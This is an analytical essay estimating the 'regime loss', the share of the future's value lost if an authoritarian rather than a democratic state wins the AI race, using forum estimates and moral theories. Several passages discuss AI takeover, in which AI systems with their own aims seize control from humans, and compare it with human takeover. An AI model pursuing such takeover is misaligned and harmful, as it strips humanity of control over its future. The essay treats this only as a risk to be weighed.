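# How much of the future's value would be lost if an authoritarian rather than a democratic state won the AI race?

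## What is being compared, and how is the loss measured?

The AI race is the competition among states and companies to be the first to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at most intellectual work. One moral argument for racing is that whoever gets there first may come to dominate the world, and an authoritarian state would use that dominance to make the long-run future worse than a democratic state would, so democracies should hurry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned of a global totalitarian dictatorship and wanted to make sure that no authoritarian country would be first to have AI that designs its own successors. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* summarizes the logic by saying that the more important someone expects AI to be, the more it matters that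 the free world has it first.

The comparison so far only ranks two outcomes. Racing leaves less time for safety work and less room for agreements with rivals, and deciding how much of these to give up requires knowing how much worse an authoritarian victory would be. Someone who thinks it would forfeit 1% of the future's value should accept far less of this sacrifice than someone who thinks it would forfeit 99%, even though both agree about who ought to win. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Supporting that claim requires a numerical estimate of the loss.

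### How a lead could settle the future

Advanced AI here means AI that can do the work of human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set the threshold at outperforming 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They argue that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast. This makes little difference while AI contributes only a tiny share of total research effort. Once AI contributes about as much as humans, the total grows much faster, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

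An AI winner is the state, or the group controlling it, that gains lasting dominance over the future through advanced AI. The most obvious route is military. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, illustrates this with the Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but its enemies had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. AI that does decades of military research in a short time could open a similar gap between countries whose military technology is now close.

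A country might also become dominant peacefully, by outgrowing the others. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if AI can replace labour, output can buy more labour, which produces more output, and the growth rate may rise with the size of the economy. In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and the leader eventually produces over 99% of world output. The leader must start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the remaining countries can trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it has more than half. The best objection is that countries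 that fall behind can copy the leader's technology. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma (2026) simulated a contest between two economies thousands of times. With a three-month head start and slow-moving capital, the leader was at least 100 times richer than the follower after 20 years in 39% of runs. With a two-year head start and fast-moving capital, the share was 62%. In every version, between a fifth and a quarter of the runs were of the kind in which early leads fade. Sytsma drew the inputs from deliberately wide ranges because nobody knows their true values, so these percentages should not be read as probabilities. They do suggest that lasting dominance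 is plausible but not certain.

Others doubt that there will be a winner at all. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, questions the premise that whoever finishes first gains a permanent advantage. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, list "not much" among the possible results of the first success, with competitors soon catching up. The loss from an authoritarian win is therefore a measure of how much it matters who wins, if someone does. A person can think it matters enormously while thinking a win unlikely.

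A state's dominance would matter less if it were temporary, as every empire's has been. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that it could last, because AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely and rulers might stop dying. The result could be lock-in, where the values or institutions guiding civilisation can no longer change, or can change only with great difficulty.

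### A scale for futures

The loss is measured as a fraction of the future's value, on a scale where 0 is a future as good as extinction and 1 is the best feasible future. Futures worse than extinction have negative values. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) places the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so humanity might reach it with extraordinary luck and skill.

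Gambles define the values between 0 (extinction) and 1 (the best feasible future). A future has value 0.10 if it is as good as a lottery with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. This is the standard construction from expected utility theory, except that it ranks prospects by how good they are rather than by what a person prefers. It works for any moral view that can rank uncertain prospects completely and consistently, including many on which things other than consequences matter. On views that treat some futures as incomparable, there may be no such number. A lottery can also be better without being permissible, since a person may hold that nobody has the right to enter humanity in it.

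A good future can still score low on this scale. A future of a hundred billion free and happy people might score 0.10 if the best feasible futures are far larger, or far better in ways that those people never notice. But such a score is hard to defend under the gamble definition, because anyone who gives that society less than 0.6 must accept that a 60% chance of the best future, with a 40% chance of extinction, would be better than the certainty of that society. MacAskill calls a future near-best if it reaches 90% of the best feasible value, and mostly-great if it reaches 50%.

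MacAskill then splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

Expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the probability that no catastrophe this century reduces the future's value to about zero. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe occurs. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) defines "about zero" as within 0.1 points of zero on a scale of 100, and counts AI takeover as well as extinction among the catastrophes. In a comment under *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill stressed that the risk in the example below covers any such near-worthless future.

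The example puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, so the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 points out of 100. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise the value to 1 × 0.1, or 10 points, a gain of 2. If every surviving future were instead the best feasible one, with the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the value would rise to 0.8 × 1, or 80 points, a gain of 72. The shortfall in quality is therefore 36 times as large a problem as the risk of catastrophe. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

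The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. It is 361 at 95% and 5%, but about 1.9 at 65% and 50%. It also compares complete solutions, and nobody knows how to bring about the best feasible future. MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to working on Flourishing. Still, the model shows that we could survive every catastrophe and lose most of the value the future could have had. Who wins the AI race matters to this kind of loss, so the argument for racing, when it concerns values, is a claim about Flourishing.

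### Regime loss and the absolute gap

Let V_D be the expected value of the future under a democratic winner and V_A its expected value under an authoritarian one, in both cases on the assumption that humans keep control of AI. The regime loss, L, is the fraction of expected value that disappears when the authoritarian state wins instead:

L = 1 − V_A / V_D

The absolute gap is V_D − V_A, the same difference expressed in points on the value scale. It equals L × V_D, so the two measures differ greatly when V_D is far from 1. Suppose that a democratic winner would bring a future worth 0.10 and an authoritarian winner one worth 0.05. Half of the expected value is lost, but the gap is only 5 points, while the democratic future falls 90 points short of the best feasible one. The table compares this case with three others. All the figures are invented.

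| V_D | V_A | Regime loss (L) | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 50% | 5 points |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% | 40 points |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | about 6% | 5 points |
| 0.10 | −0.02 | 120% | 12 points |

Both measures are necessary because people compare the loss with different things. The fraction suits comparisons with a risk of losing the future altogether, since that disaster would eliminate whatever value the future would have had. Points suit comparisons with other ways of improving the future.

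Another advantage of the fraction is that the unit of value cancels out of L, which matters because people with different ideas of the best feasible future are using different units. L still depends on which outcome counts as zero. Forethought notes that if humans died out, aliens might settle this part of the cosmos instead, and then a human future deserves credit only for what it adds. Subtracting 0.02 from both values in the first row to account for this leaves the gap at 5 points but raises the regime loss from 50% to 62.5%.

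In the last row L exceeds 1. A loss of 120% looks like a mistake, but it follows from a negative V_A: the authoritarian winner destroys all the value that the democratic winner would have produced and then adds something worse than nothing. Such futures are not absurd. Forethought, in discussing how power might persist, suggests that people who fight their way to global dictatorship are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths, and that one of them might torture enemies for entertainment. V_A does not have to be negative for this to matter, because it is an average. Imagine an authoritarian winner who brings a future worth 0.06 with 95% probability and one worth −0.50 with 5% probability. The average is 0.032. Against a V_D of 0.10, the regime loss is 68%; without the terrible tail it would be 40%. (If V_D itself were zero or negative the formula would stop making sense, and only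 the gap would be usable.)

### Three comparisons that often run together

Here, a state counts as democratic or authoritarian according to its institutions when it wins the race. Voters can remove a democratic winner's leaders in free elections, and independent courts bind them. An authoritarian winner's leaders face neither check. Countries with real elections but courts that defer to the government fall in between. Either kind of state could change after winning. A commenter under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a forum post of June 2026, complained that people imagine an American victory as a victory for democracy, when it would be a victory for whoever held office at the time. The complaint is fair, so V_D averages over democratic winners that stay democratic and those that suffer capture, in which one person or a small group takes the state's power. Amodei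 wants democracies armed with AI but shares this worry, because AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government could get around its usual safeguards.

Whether one person or many people rule a state is a separate question from whether it is authoritarian or democratic. Rival factions within a party can run an authoritarian state, and a president can subvert a democratic one. Much of the apparent evidence about authoritarian states is about sole rulers. For example, Forethought argues that a dictator need never hear an opposing view, and that dictatorship forgoes the gains from trade between people with different moral outlooks. These arguments apply to an authoritarian winner only to the extent that one person is in charge, but they apply fully to a democracy captured by one person. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar describes how far either form of one-person rule would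 be from the present, when over two billion people live in electoral democracies and no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income.

The comparison also depends on the size of each side's share. The world may stay divided, and Amodei fears that it could split into autocratic spheres, none of which can conquer the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a totalitarian regime permanently seizing 1% of all resources could matter for the value of the future. In a divided world, the policy question is how much influence the authoritarian side ends up with. A commenter in the forum thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* wrote that people almost never choose between American and Chinese AI, and that a more realistic choice is between China arriving 6 to 12 months after the United States and 3 to 6 months after.

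Suppose V_D is still 0.10, V_A is still 0.05, and value is proportional to each side's share of resources. If the authoritarian share grows from 20% to 30%, the total value falls from 0.090 to 0.085. That is a loss of under 6%, compared with 50% for outright authoritarian victory. Proportionality may understate the loss, since hostile powers can threaten and fight each other. But an argument that uses the loss from total victory to justify policies based on a few months' lead conflates two different outcomes.

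### What the number leaves out

Regime loss is measured on the assumption that there is no AI takeover, in which AI systems with aims of their own gain control of the future from humans. Which country is more likely to keep control of its AI is a separate question, about Surviving, though the two are easy to confuse. Another commenter in the same thread argued that we should ask whether a country's laboratories would produce an obedient superintelligence before asking what its leaders would do with it. Someone might favour an American victory solely because they think American laboratories are more likely to keep control of their AI, while putting L at zero.

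Most of the literature compares the United States and China. Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest concern, ahead of the democracies that are competitive in AI, and Forethought uses American or Chinese hegemony as its example of a fork in history. The choice is natural, since these are the two leading AI powers, but it narrows the question. People in the forum debates argue about Xi Jinping's dislike of welfare spending, the repression in Xinjiang, Donald Trump's character and inequality in America. These points are about two current governments and apply much less to a coalition of European democracies or an autocracy with a different party and past. Leaders can also change before anyone wins. An estimate for the United States and China is one instance of the regime loss, and possibly an unusual one.

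## What numbers have people put on the difference?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the regime loss. A few people have given figures for related quantities, and more have said which winner they would prefer without saying by how much. Nearly all of this comes from comment threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people who worry about AI risk discuss it.

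### Two-fifths and three-fifths

The closest thing to an estimate is a reply on LessWrong from October 2025, in which a participant attributed perhaps 2/5 of the badness of a Chinese victory to a higher chance of AI takeover and 3/5 to a worse far future if no takeover happened. The participant was answering someone who had asked why a Chinese victory would raise the risk of catastrophe, when the Chinese government looked more willing than the American one to shut down a profitable technology.

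The 3/5 is a share of a total that the participant never stated, so it is not L. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be slightly worse and someone who thinks it would be ruinous could both accept the same split. Getting from the split to L requires the probability of takeover under each winner. Call these p_D for the democratic winner and p_A for the authoritarian one, and suppose for simplicity that a future after AI takeover is worth nothing. The expected value lost when the authoritarian state wins is then

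(p_A − p_D) × V_D + (1 − p_A) × (V_D − V_A)

The first term is the cost of the extra takeover risk. The second is the cost of a worse future in the cases where humans keep control. If the second term is one and a half times the first, as the split implies, then

L = 1.5 × (p_A − p_D) / (1 − p_A)

If the chance of takeover is 30% under a democratic winner, L is about 4% when the chance under an authoritarian winner is 32%, 25% when it is 40%, and 60% when it is 50%. The participant gave neither probability, so the split is compatible with all three values of L.

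Even someone who knew both takeover probabilities would have to choose which future's value to count as lost. The formula counts each extra takeover as a loss of V_D, the value of the democratic future it replaces. But an authoritarian victory that ends in takeover also destroys an authoritarian future, so one could use V_A instead. If the chances of takeover are 30% and 50%, switching from V_D to V_A cuts L from 60% to 30%.

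The participant also pointed out that some of the extra takeover risk would accompany a Chinese victory without resulting from it. China is behind, so its victory would probably mean that the race had been close, and in a close race both sides are tempted to skimp on safety. That part of the risk belongs in the 2/5 only if the figure is meant to include what a Chinese victory would indicate as well as what it would cause.

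Others in the discussion weighed the two reasons differently. One thought that most people who fear a Chinese victory mainly worry about a less valuable future. Another favoured an American lead for both reasons: it would allow more time for safety work, and an obedient Chinese superintelligence would do worse things than an obedient American one. This person gave the first reason somewhat more weight, but would not have been surprised to reverse the order within six months. Someone else reportedly gave takeover as the main reason in one social setting and Chinese values in another. If people choose the reason they expect to persuade their listener, the split they give between the two is weak evidence even of what they believe.

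### Aliens and AIs as yardsticks

In a 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum about how bad AI takeover would be, one commenter compared human control of the universe with control by other beings. Handing the universe to aliens would preserve 50–90% of the value, the commenter guessed, with the reduction reflecting doubt about what aliens want, since some might be sadistic or lack empathy. AIs that had taken over would preserve only 10–30%, because a successful takeover would be a sign that their developers had failed to give them good values. (Dogs engineered to be as intelligent as humans would be pretty good too.)

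These figures correspond to losses of 10–50% and 70–90%. The commenter did not define zero, but the percentages make most sense if it is a future in which nothing valuable happens, which is close to extinction, the zero of the value scale. Neither figure is a regime loss, because neither compares two human regimes. Anyone who accepts the figures can still use them to put a ceiling on L, given an assumption about how well an authoritarian winner would do. If it would do at least as well as AIs that had seized power, L cannot be much above 70–90%. If it would do at least as well as typical aliens, the ceiling falls to somewhere between 10% and 50%.

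The premise about aliens is hard to judge because the commenter was averaging over all the species that might have evolved elsewhere, whereas an authoritarian winner is one particular group that has beaten every rival. The ceilings also depend on the baseline. "Human control" could include control by authoritarian humans. If democratic winners do better, its average value would then be lower than V_D, so a given fraction of it would be a smaller fraction of V_D, and the ceilings would be somewhat higher. But the commenter may have had a Western baseline in mind, since they expressed more trust in the decisions of current Western power structures and AI companies than in the motives that training would probably give to AIs.

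The other person in the exchange thought it bizarre to trust aliens more than AIs, which at least learn from human data. When asked for numbers, they valued a future with AI built the next day at 100% if the AI was aligned (shared its makers' values) and 15% if it was not. For AI built a century later, the figures were 50% and 25%. Unaligned AI therefore destroys 85% of the value in the first case and half of it in the second. The losses differ because the things this person cares about include the people now alive, their communities and their present values, much of which will be gone in a hundred years whoever builds the AI.

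The 15% falls inside the other commenter's range of 10–30%, although the two disagreed about much else. Their agreement is weak evidence, because one had spent about a day on the question and the other had not thought much about the exact numbers. The first also guessed that all the people whose opinions were worth deferring to had together spent less than three years of full-time work on it.

Published work on AI takeover is no more precise. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* predicts that a takeover would make the future "much less good" even if humanity survives, but does not estimate the fraction of value lost.

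Some people also reject the premise that humans who seize power would do at least as well as AIs that seize it. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that a person who used AI to take over the world could plausibly be worse, because current models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people are, and developers can choose what an AI learns from and watch what it does. Both the human and the AI look worse once we suppose that they have taken over. An AI takeover suggests that the attempt to align the AI failed completely, and its values might be so strange that it would produce nothing worthwhile. That outcome is less likely with a human. In a comment on the piece, a former member of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent extreme suffering in the future, recalled that several people had considered the question and reached the opposite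 conclusion.

If Forethought's suspicion is correct, the 70–90% ceiling does not hold for an authoritarian state that one person controls. But the suspicion also applies to a democracy that has been captured, so V_D would be lower too, by an amount that depends on how likely capture is.

### Rankings without numbers

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) is the fullest attempt to compare a future led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) with one led by the United States. OscarD, who is not American, wanted to know whether he preferred an American lead merely because of his friendships and travels. He concluded that the average person in a CCP-led future would probably have fairly high welfare, but that such a future would miss most of the possible value. He blamed China's system of government more than its culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and does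 far better on liberalism and openness to new ideas. That makes his judgement more relevant to L than most comparisons of China and the United States.

"Most of the value" places V_A below 0.5 on the value scale, which does not imply that L is over 50%. If V_A were 0.05 and V_D were 0.06, the CCP-led future would miss 95% of the possible value, but L would be only 17%. OscarD plainly thinks V_D is higher than V_A, and says the difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be astronomical, but he does not estimate how likely a democratic winner would be to reach the excellent one.

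Two days later Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, replied that he was torn and might slightly prefer the CCP-dominated future, despite his family's history with the party. He was more concerned that both futures would be incredibly risky if advanced AI arrived soon. A slight preference for the CCP would make L slightly negative if it applied to futures in which humans keep control. But he was comparing the futures as a whole, so his preference may partly reflect his view of takeover risk.

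One of Dai's reasons was that belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West. David Althaus answered in February 2026 with a survey in which he and his colleagues had asked people in several countries whether they agreed with statements such as "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". About 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans.

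Dai suspected that the Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. The researchers had kept only 1,084 of 2,980 participants, after removing those who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave impossible answers, but Dai thought some careless respondents might remain. Clare Harris, who analysed the data, replied that random answers would rarely meet the study's main criterion. To be counted, a respondent had to agree with the statement about hell, choose "Forever" from a list of 11 durations, and say that at least 1% of people deserved such punishment. Someone clicking at random would choose "Forever" one time in eleven, so at most about 9% of random clickers would be counted, and including them would lower a figure of 16–19%. This reasoning doesn't cover respondents who lazily agreed with everything and always picked the last option.

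Even if the figures are accurate, they are weak evidence about L, because they describe ordinary people, whom the leaders of an authoritarian winner would not need to consult. Public opinion should matter more in a democracy, so the American figure may be better evidence about V_D than the Chinese figure is about V_A.

Commenters on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a LessWrong post of April 2025, disagreed about which country's AGI would be better. One, sammyboiz, expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally and considered this at least 100 times as important as free speech. Such numbers are rare, but this one compares the importance of two goods and doesn't measure the value of either future. Mitchell Porter sketched an argument that a superintelligence would be so powerful that the differences among human political systems would be almost negligible by comparison.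 Taken to its conclusion, this would put L near zero, although Porter thought that the culture and psychology of the people involved might still matter. Afterimage favored America but saw little hope in either case for people who are neither American nor Chinese.

One commenter on *China Derangement Syndrome*, a post that disputes the idea of China as an aggressive power, guessed that the long-term future would look better if American actors had more bargaining power over it. The commenter imagined governments dividing space among themselves, with the Chinese parts remaining as illiberal as China is now. The guess concerns shares of the future and doesn't require anyone to win outright.

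Another commenter there proposed measuring how many people a state represses at home and how many it kills in foreign wars, instead of relying on impressions. America does badly on both, and its incarceration rate is about five times China's. Critics replied that a count of prisoners misses censorship and restrictions on movement, and the commenter later conceded that incarceration was weaker evidence than it had seemed. On wars, a critic argued that China has had little ability to fight far from its borders, which may explain its record. Better statistics would not solve the larger problem that no one has shown how a government's present conduct translates into the value of a future in which it has no rivals.

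Some people rank individual leaders. A commenter under *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* conceded that an obedient Chinese superintelligence might be no worse than a nationalized American one under the Trump administration, but expected the next administration to be better. The same commenter also preferred the heads of AI companies to the CCP. In the thread *or block deployment when we actually really should deploy*, a commenter strongly preferred Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis or Elon Musk to Xi Jinping, but objected to treating this as a preference for one country over another. Voters cannot remove the head of a company, so if one of these men controlled the future, a democratic state would not have won, and preferring him to Xi does not settle the sign of L.

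When someone on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the preference for an American victory was anything more than patriotism, several people favoured the United States because it respects personal freedom more. An Indonesian respondent thought America's crimes abroad might be worse than China's, citing its support for the general who came to power during Indonesia's massacres of 1965. An Australian preferred taking a chance on uncontrolled AI to letting either government rule for eternity, and would rather be a paper clip than a serf. If they meant that literally, V_D and V_A are both below zero, and only the absolute gap between them can be measured.

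### The estimates side by side

The table gives the figures first and then the clearest rankings.

| Source | Comparison | Judgement | Implication for L |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong participant, 2025 | Chinese and American victory | 2/5 of the badness from takeover, 3/5 from a worse future | Positive, but its size depends on takeover probabilities |
| Forum commenter, 2023 | Aliens and human control | Aliens preserve 50–90% of the value | At most 10–50%, if an authoritarian winner does as well as aliens |
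| Same commenter | AIs after takeover and human control | AIs preserve 10–30% of the value | At most about 70–90%, if an authoritarian winner does as well as these AIs |
| Second forum commenter, 2023 | Unaligned and aligned AI | 15% against 100% now; 25% against 50% in a century | At most 85% or 50%, on the same condition |
| OscarD | CCP-led future and what is possible | Misses most of the value | Positive, size unknown |
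| Wei Dai, 2025 | CCP-dominated and Western-led future | Torn, perhaps slightly prefers the CCP | Near zero or slightly negative, if takeover risk is left out |
| Commenter on *China Derangement Syndrome* | American and Chinese bargaining power | More American power is better | Positive, size unknown |

All the numbers in the table come from two or three people, since the LessWrong participant of 2025 may also have been one of the commenters of 2023. They gave their numbers while arguing, after reading what others had written, and without agreeing on a definition of value. None of them gave separate values for a democratic and an authoritarian future, and calculating L requires at least those two values. MacAskill's figure of 10% for Flourishing doesn't provide them either, because it is an example and averages over every kind of winner.

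There seems to be no expert poll or forecasting question either. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* calls the preference for an American victory accepted wisdom in the West, though its author had not seen a survey. Forecasting sites would struggle to host the question because they need outcomes that somebody can check. Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman, Toby Ord and Daniel Kokotajlo, who have written at length about AI or the long-run future, do not seem to have published a figure. Amodei, Andreessen and Aschenbrenner have argued publicly that an authoritarian victory would be a disaster, without estimating what fraction of the future's value would be lost.

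The sample is also narrow because most of the people in it write in English on two closely connected websites, and many already think that the far future matters enormously. Wei Dai has family ties to China, and one person who answered the forum question grew up in Hong Kong, but the sample includes almost no one living in mainland China. It also includes almost no historians of dictatorship or political scientists who study how authoritarian governments change, although they know more than most of these commenters about what such governments do once their power is secure.

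## How much does the answer depend on what makes a future good?

Two people could agree about everything each winner would do and still disagree about the regime loss, because they value the results differently. Someone who cares only about happiness would see little loss in a prosperous and gentle dictatorship, while someone who thinks people should govern themselves would see much more. Someone who thinks that only a few exceptional futures are worth much would largely ignore living standards and ask which winner was more likely to produce one.

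### Welfare under a secure ruler

A forum post comparing a CCP-led future with an American-led one uses largely utilitarian reasoning, judging each future by the wellbeing of everyone in it. Much of the misery of authoritarian rule comes from poverty and from rulers' fear of losing power, and advanced AI could reduce both. A government that everyone knows can't be overthrown has less to fear from protests and dissident speech. If tiny drones could incapacitate anyone who tried violence, the police would have less reason to hunt for dangerous opinions in advance. AI could also process the information that central planners have always lacked, so even an inefficient planned economy would probably avoid catastrophes like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrial campaign that ended in famine. The post gives little weight to today's persecution of Tibetans and Uyghurs because the victims would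 be a tiny fraction of the trillions of people who might live in the future.

The author also gave two objections, that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when firmly entrenched, and that freedom of speech may add little to people's lives if nothing they say can change anything. History is not quite a test of the argument, because no past ruler has been as secure as an AI winner would be. North Korea's rulers come fairly close, at least domestically. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus and colleagues), the regime has lasted since 1948, nearly half the population is malnourished, and political prisoners face torture and forced labour. South Koreans are more than 20 times as wealthy. North Korea's rulers might behave differently if they had no foreign enemies or possible plotters to worry about, but three generations of one family have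 ruled without becoming noticeably kinder.

AI might not make authoritarian rulers secure. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that it will weaken them in the long run, because the threats they use on people do not work on autonomous AI agents. Automation would also leave many citizens redundant and disaffected, which is dangerous for a government that justifies its rule by delivering economic growth. L leaves out takeover risk, which covers disobedient AI, so only the point about disaffected citizens bears on L. Even then, a ruler with enormous wealth could pay them off, and one with obedient robot police would hardly need their cooperation.

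Anyone who accepts the welfare argument and cares only about welfare should think L is low. If an authoritarian winner governed as many people as a democratic winner would, and those people were 90% as well off, L would be 10%.

### Freedom for its own sake

The forum author conceded that an authoritarian victory looks considerably worse to people who value democracy, diversity or human rights regardless of their effects on welfare. Such people can accept every prediction above and still object. Even if a secure ruler lets everyone say, read and worship what they like, people keep these liberties only for as long as the ruler allows it, and they have no say in the decisions that shape their society. The traditional comparison is with the slave of a kind master, who may live comfortably but isn't free.

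Valuing self-government separately from welfare raises L, even if people are equally happy under either winner. Suppose that welfare makes up 80% of a future's value and self-government the other 20%, and that welfare scores 0.9 whoever wins. The future is then worth 0.92 if a democratic winner preserves self-government and 0.72 if an authoritarian state wins, so L is about 22%. If a democratic winner has a 30% chance of capture, which would end self-government, V_D falls to 0.86 and L to about 16%.

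Hedonists, who hold that only conscious experience matters in itself, would reject the extra 20%. In their 2025 essay *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse illustrate the disagreement with "happiness machines", beings that feel constant bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A universe full of them could be close to ideal to a hedonist but worth almost nothing to someone who also values friendship, knowledge and achievement. So if an authoritarian winner filled space with blissful, obedient minds, it might have created one of the best futures or lost nearly all of the future's value, depending on the theory of wellbeing.

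Some people also think a great future has to come about legitimately, a question MacAskill sets aside. If they are right, an authoritarian conquest would taint whatever followed. But domination by a democracy would have a similar fault, since most of humanity could not vote in its elections.

### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

Most people would be delighted with the future of a hundred billion free and happy people mentioned earlier, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call common-sense utopia. Wars have ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. An easygoing liberal would say this future is at least half as good as the best feasible one. If so, a winner who kept the peace, shared the abundance and left people alone would secure most of the available value.

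MacAskill and Moorhouse think the easygoing view is probably wrong, because a single flaw can remove most of a future's value without troubling anyone who lives in it. In the past, even the victims of slavery and the subjugation of women often did not see that these were wrong. An advanced society might make a similar mistake by treating digital minds as property, or by giving them the vote, if human values are especially important and digital voters soon outnumber human ones. It might also be far too small, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. Many of these are mistakes only on some moral views, and avoiding them would be a mistake on others, so often no cautious policy is acceptable on all reasonable views.

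One way to model this fragility is to treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In the essay's simplest version, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so each added factor halves the expected product. With five factors, the expected product is about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile reaches only 0.48. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on five factors but 0.03 on a sixth is worth about 0.02.

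If a future's value is the product of several factors, modest faults in an authoritarian winner can cause a large loss. Suppose it does 10% worse than a democratic winner on each of five factors. The share of value lost, L, is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% if value is the average of the factors. If an authoritarian winner matched the democratic one on four factors but did half as well on the fifth, say autonomy, the product would fall by half.

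The model is only an illustration, and it probably makes good futures look too rare by assuming that the factors are independent. A society that treats digital minds well may also be more likely to get population size or the distribution of resources right, and factors that rise together have a higher expected product than independent ones with the same averages. Nobody knows how many factors there are.

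### Value with and without a ceiling

How narrow the target is also depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, doubling the resources doubles the value, if they are used equally well. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could eventually affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Common-sense utopia, which stays in the solar system, would achieve a far smaller fraction.

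On a linear view, the best future would not only settle all those galaxies but also fill nearly all of them with whatever arrangement of matter and energy yields the most value per unit. If that arrangement is many times better than an ordinary good life, a universe full of ordinary good lives would miss most of the value it could have had. As evidence that some experiences are vastly better than others, the essay cites a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. It also quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that he meant it. This is weak evidence about minds that nobody has built. But people who are unsure how much better the best arrangement could be should give some weight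 to very large differences, which raise its expected value.

Awkwardly, a linear view also ranks a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. The usual remedy is a bounded view, on which value has a ceiling and further good things add less and less as a future approaches it. A ceiling usually doesn't make near-best futures easy to reach, though it may seem to.

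If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, then in practice value probably still rises in proportion to the resources humanity uses well, as it does on a linear view. The universe probably contains vast numbers of other civilisations, so humanity can change the total only slightly, and the curve is almost straight over such a small range.

The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. The way bad things are counted then becomes decisive. Suppose good and bad things have separate ceilings of the same height. Suppose also that common-sense utopia, which occupies one star system, is more than halfway to the ceiling for good things. One star system full of comparable misery is then more than halfway to the ceiling for bad things. There are about 10²² stars within reach. A civilisation that filled all but one of them with happy people, and the last with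 misery, would lose more than half of its value. Anyone who holds this view cannot dismiss a persecuted minority on the grounds that it would be a tiny share of the population, as the forum author did.

The easygoing exception is a view that subtracts the bad things from the good before applying a low ceiling to the total, so that a surplus of happiness can make up for a great deal of misery. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this implausible. Suppose a million galaxies of misery were exactly offset by enough galaxies of happiness to make the whole no better than extinction. On this view, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make that future mostly great. That is strange, but so is a theory on which one miserable star system ruins 10²² happy ones. Someone who is surer that common-sense utopia would be a triumph than of any theory about adding up value could reasonably stay easygoing.

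### One forecast, two losses

Suppose a democratic winner has a 10% chance of bringing a near-best future, an authoritarian winner has a 2% chance, and either brings ordinary abundance otherwise. Let a near-best future be worth 1. On an easygoing view, abundance might be worth slightly over 0.94 under the democratic winner and slightly under 0.90 under the authoritarian one, where people are less free. The averages are then 0.95 and 0.90, and L is about 5%. If only near-best futures count, abundance is worth roughly nothing, so the same probabilities give averages of 0.10 and 0.02, and L is 80%.

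The absolute gap changes much less, from 5 points to 8. Someone with easygoing standards expects to lose a small part of a very good future, while someone who counts only near-best futures as good expects to lose most of a small chance of getting one.

Many people would give ordinary abundance a value between these extremes. The table keeps the 10% and 2% chances of a near-best future and gives abundance the same value whichever state wins, so the whole loss comes from the difference between those chances.

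| Value of ordinary abundance | V_D | V_A | Regime loss (L) | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 80% | 8 points |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 73% | 7.9 points |
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 38% | 7.2 points |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 7% | 4 points |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1% | 0.8 points |

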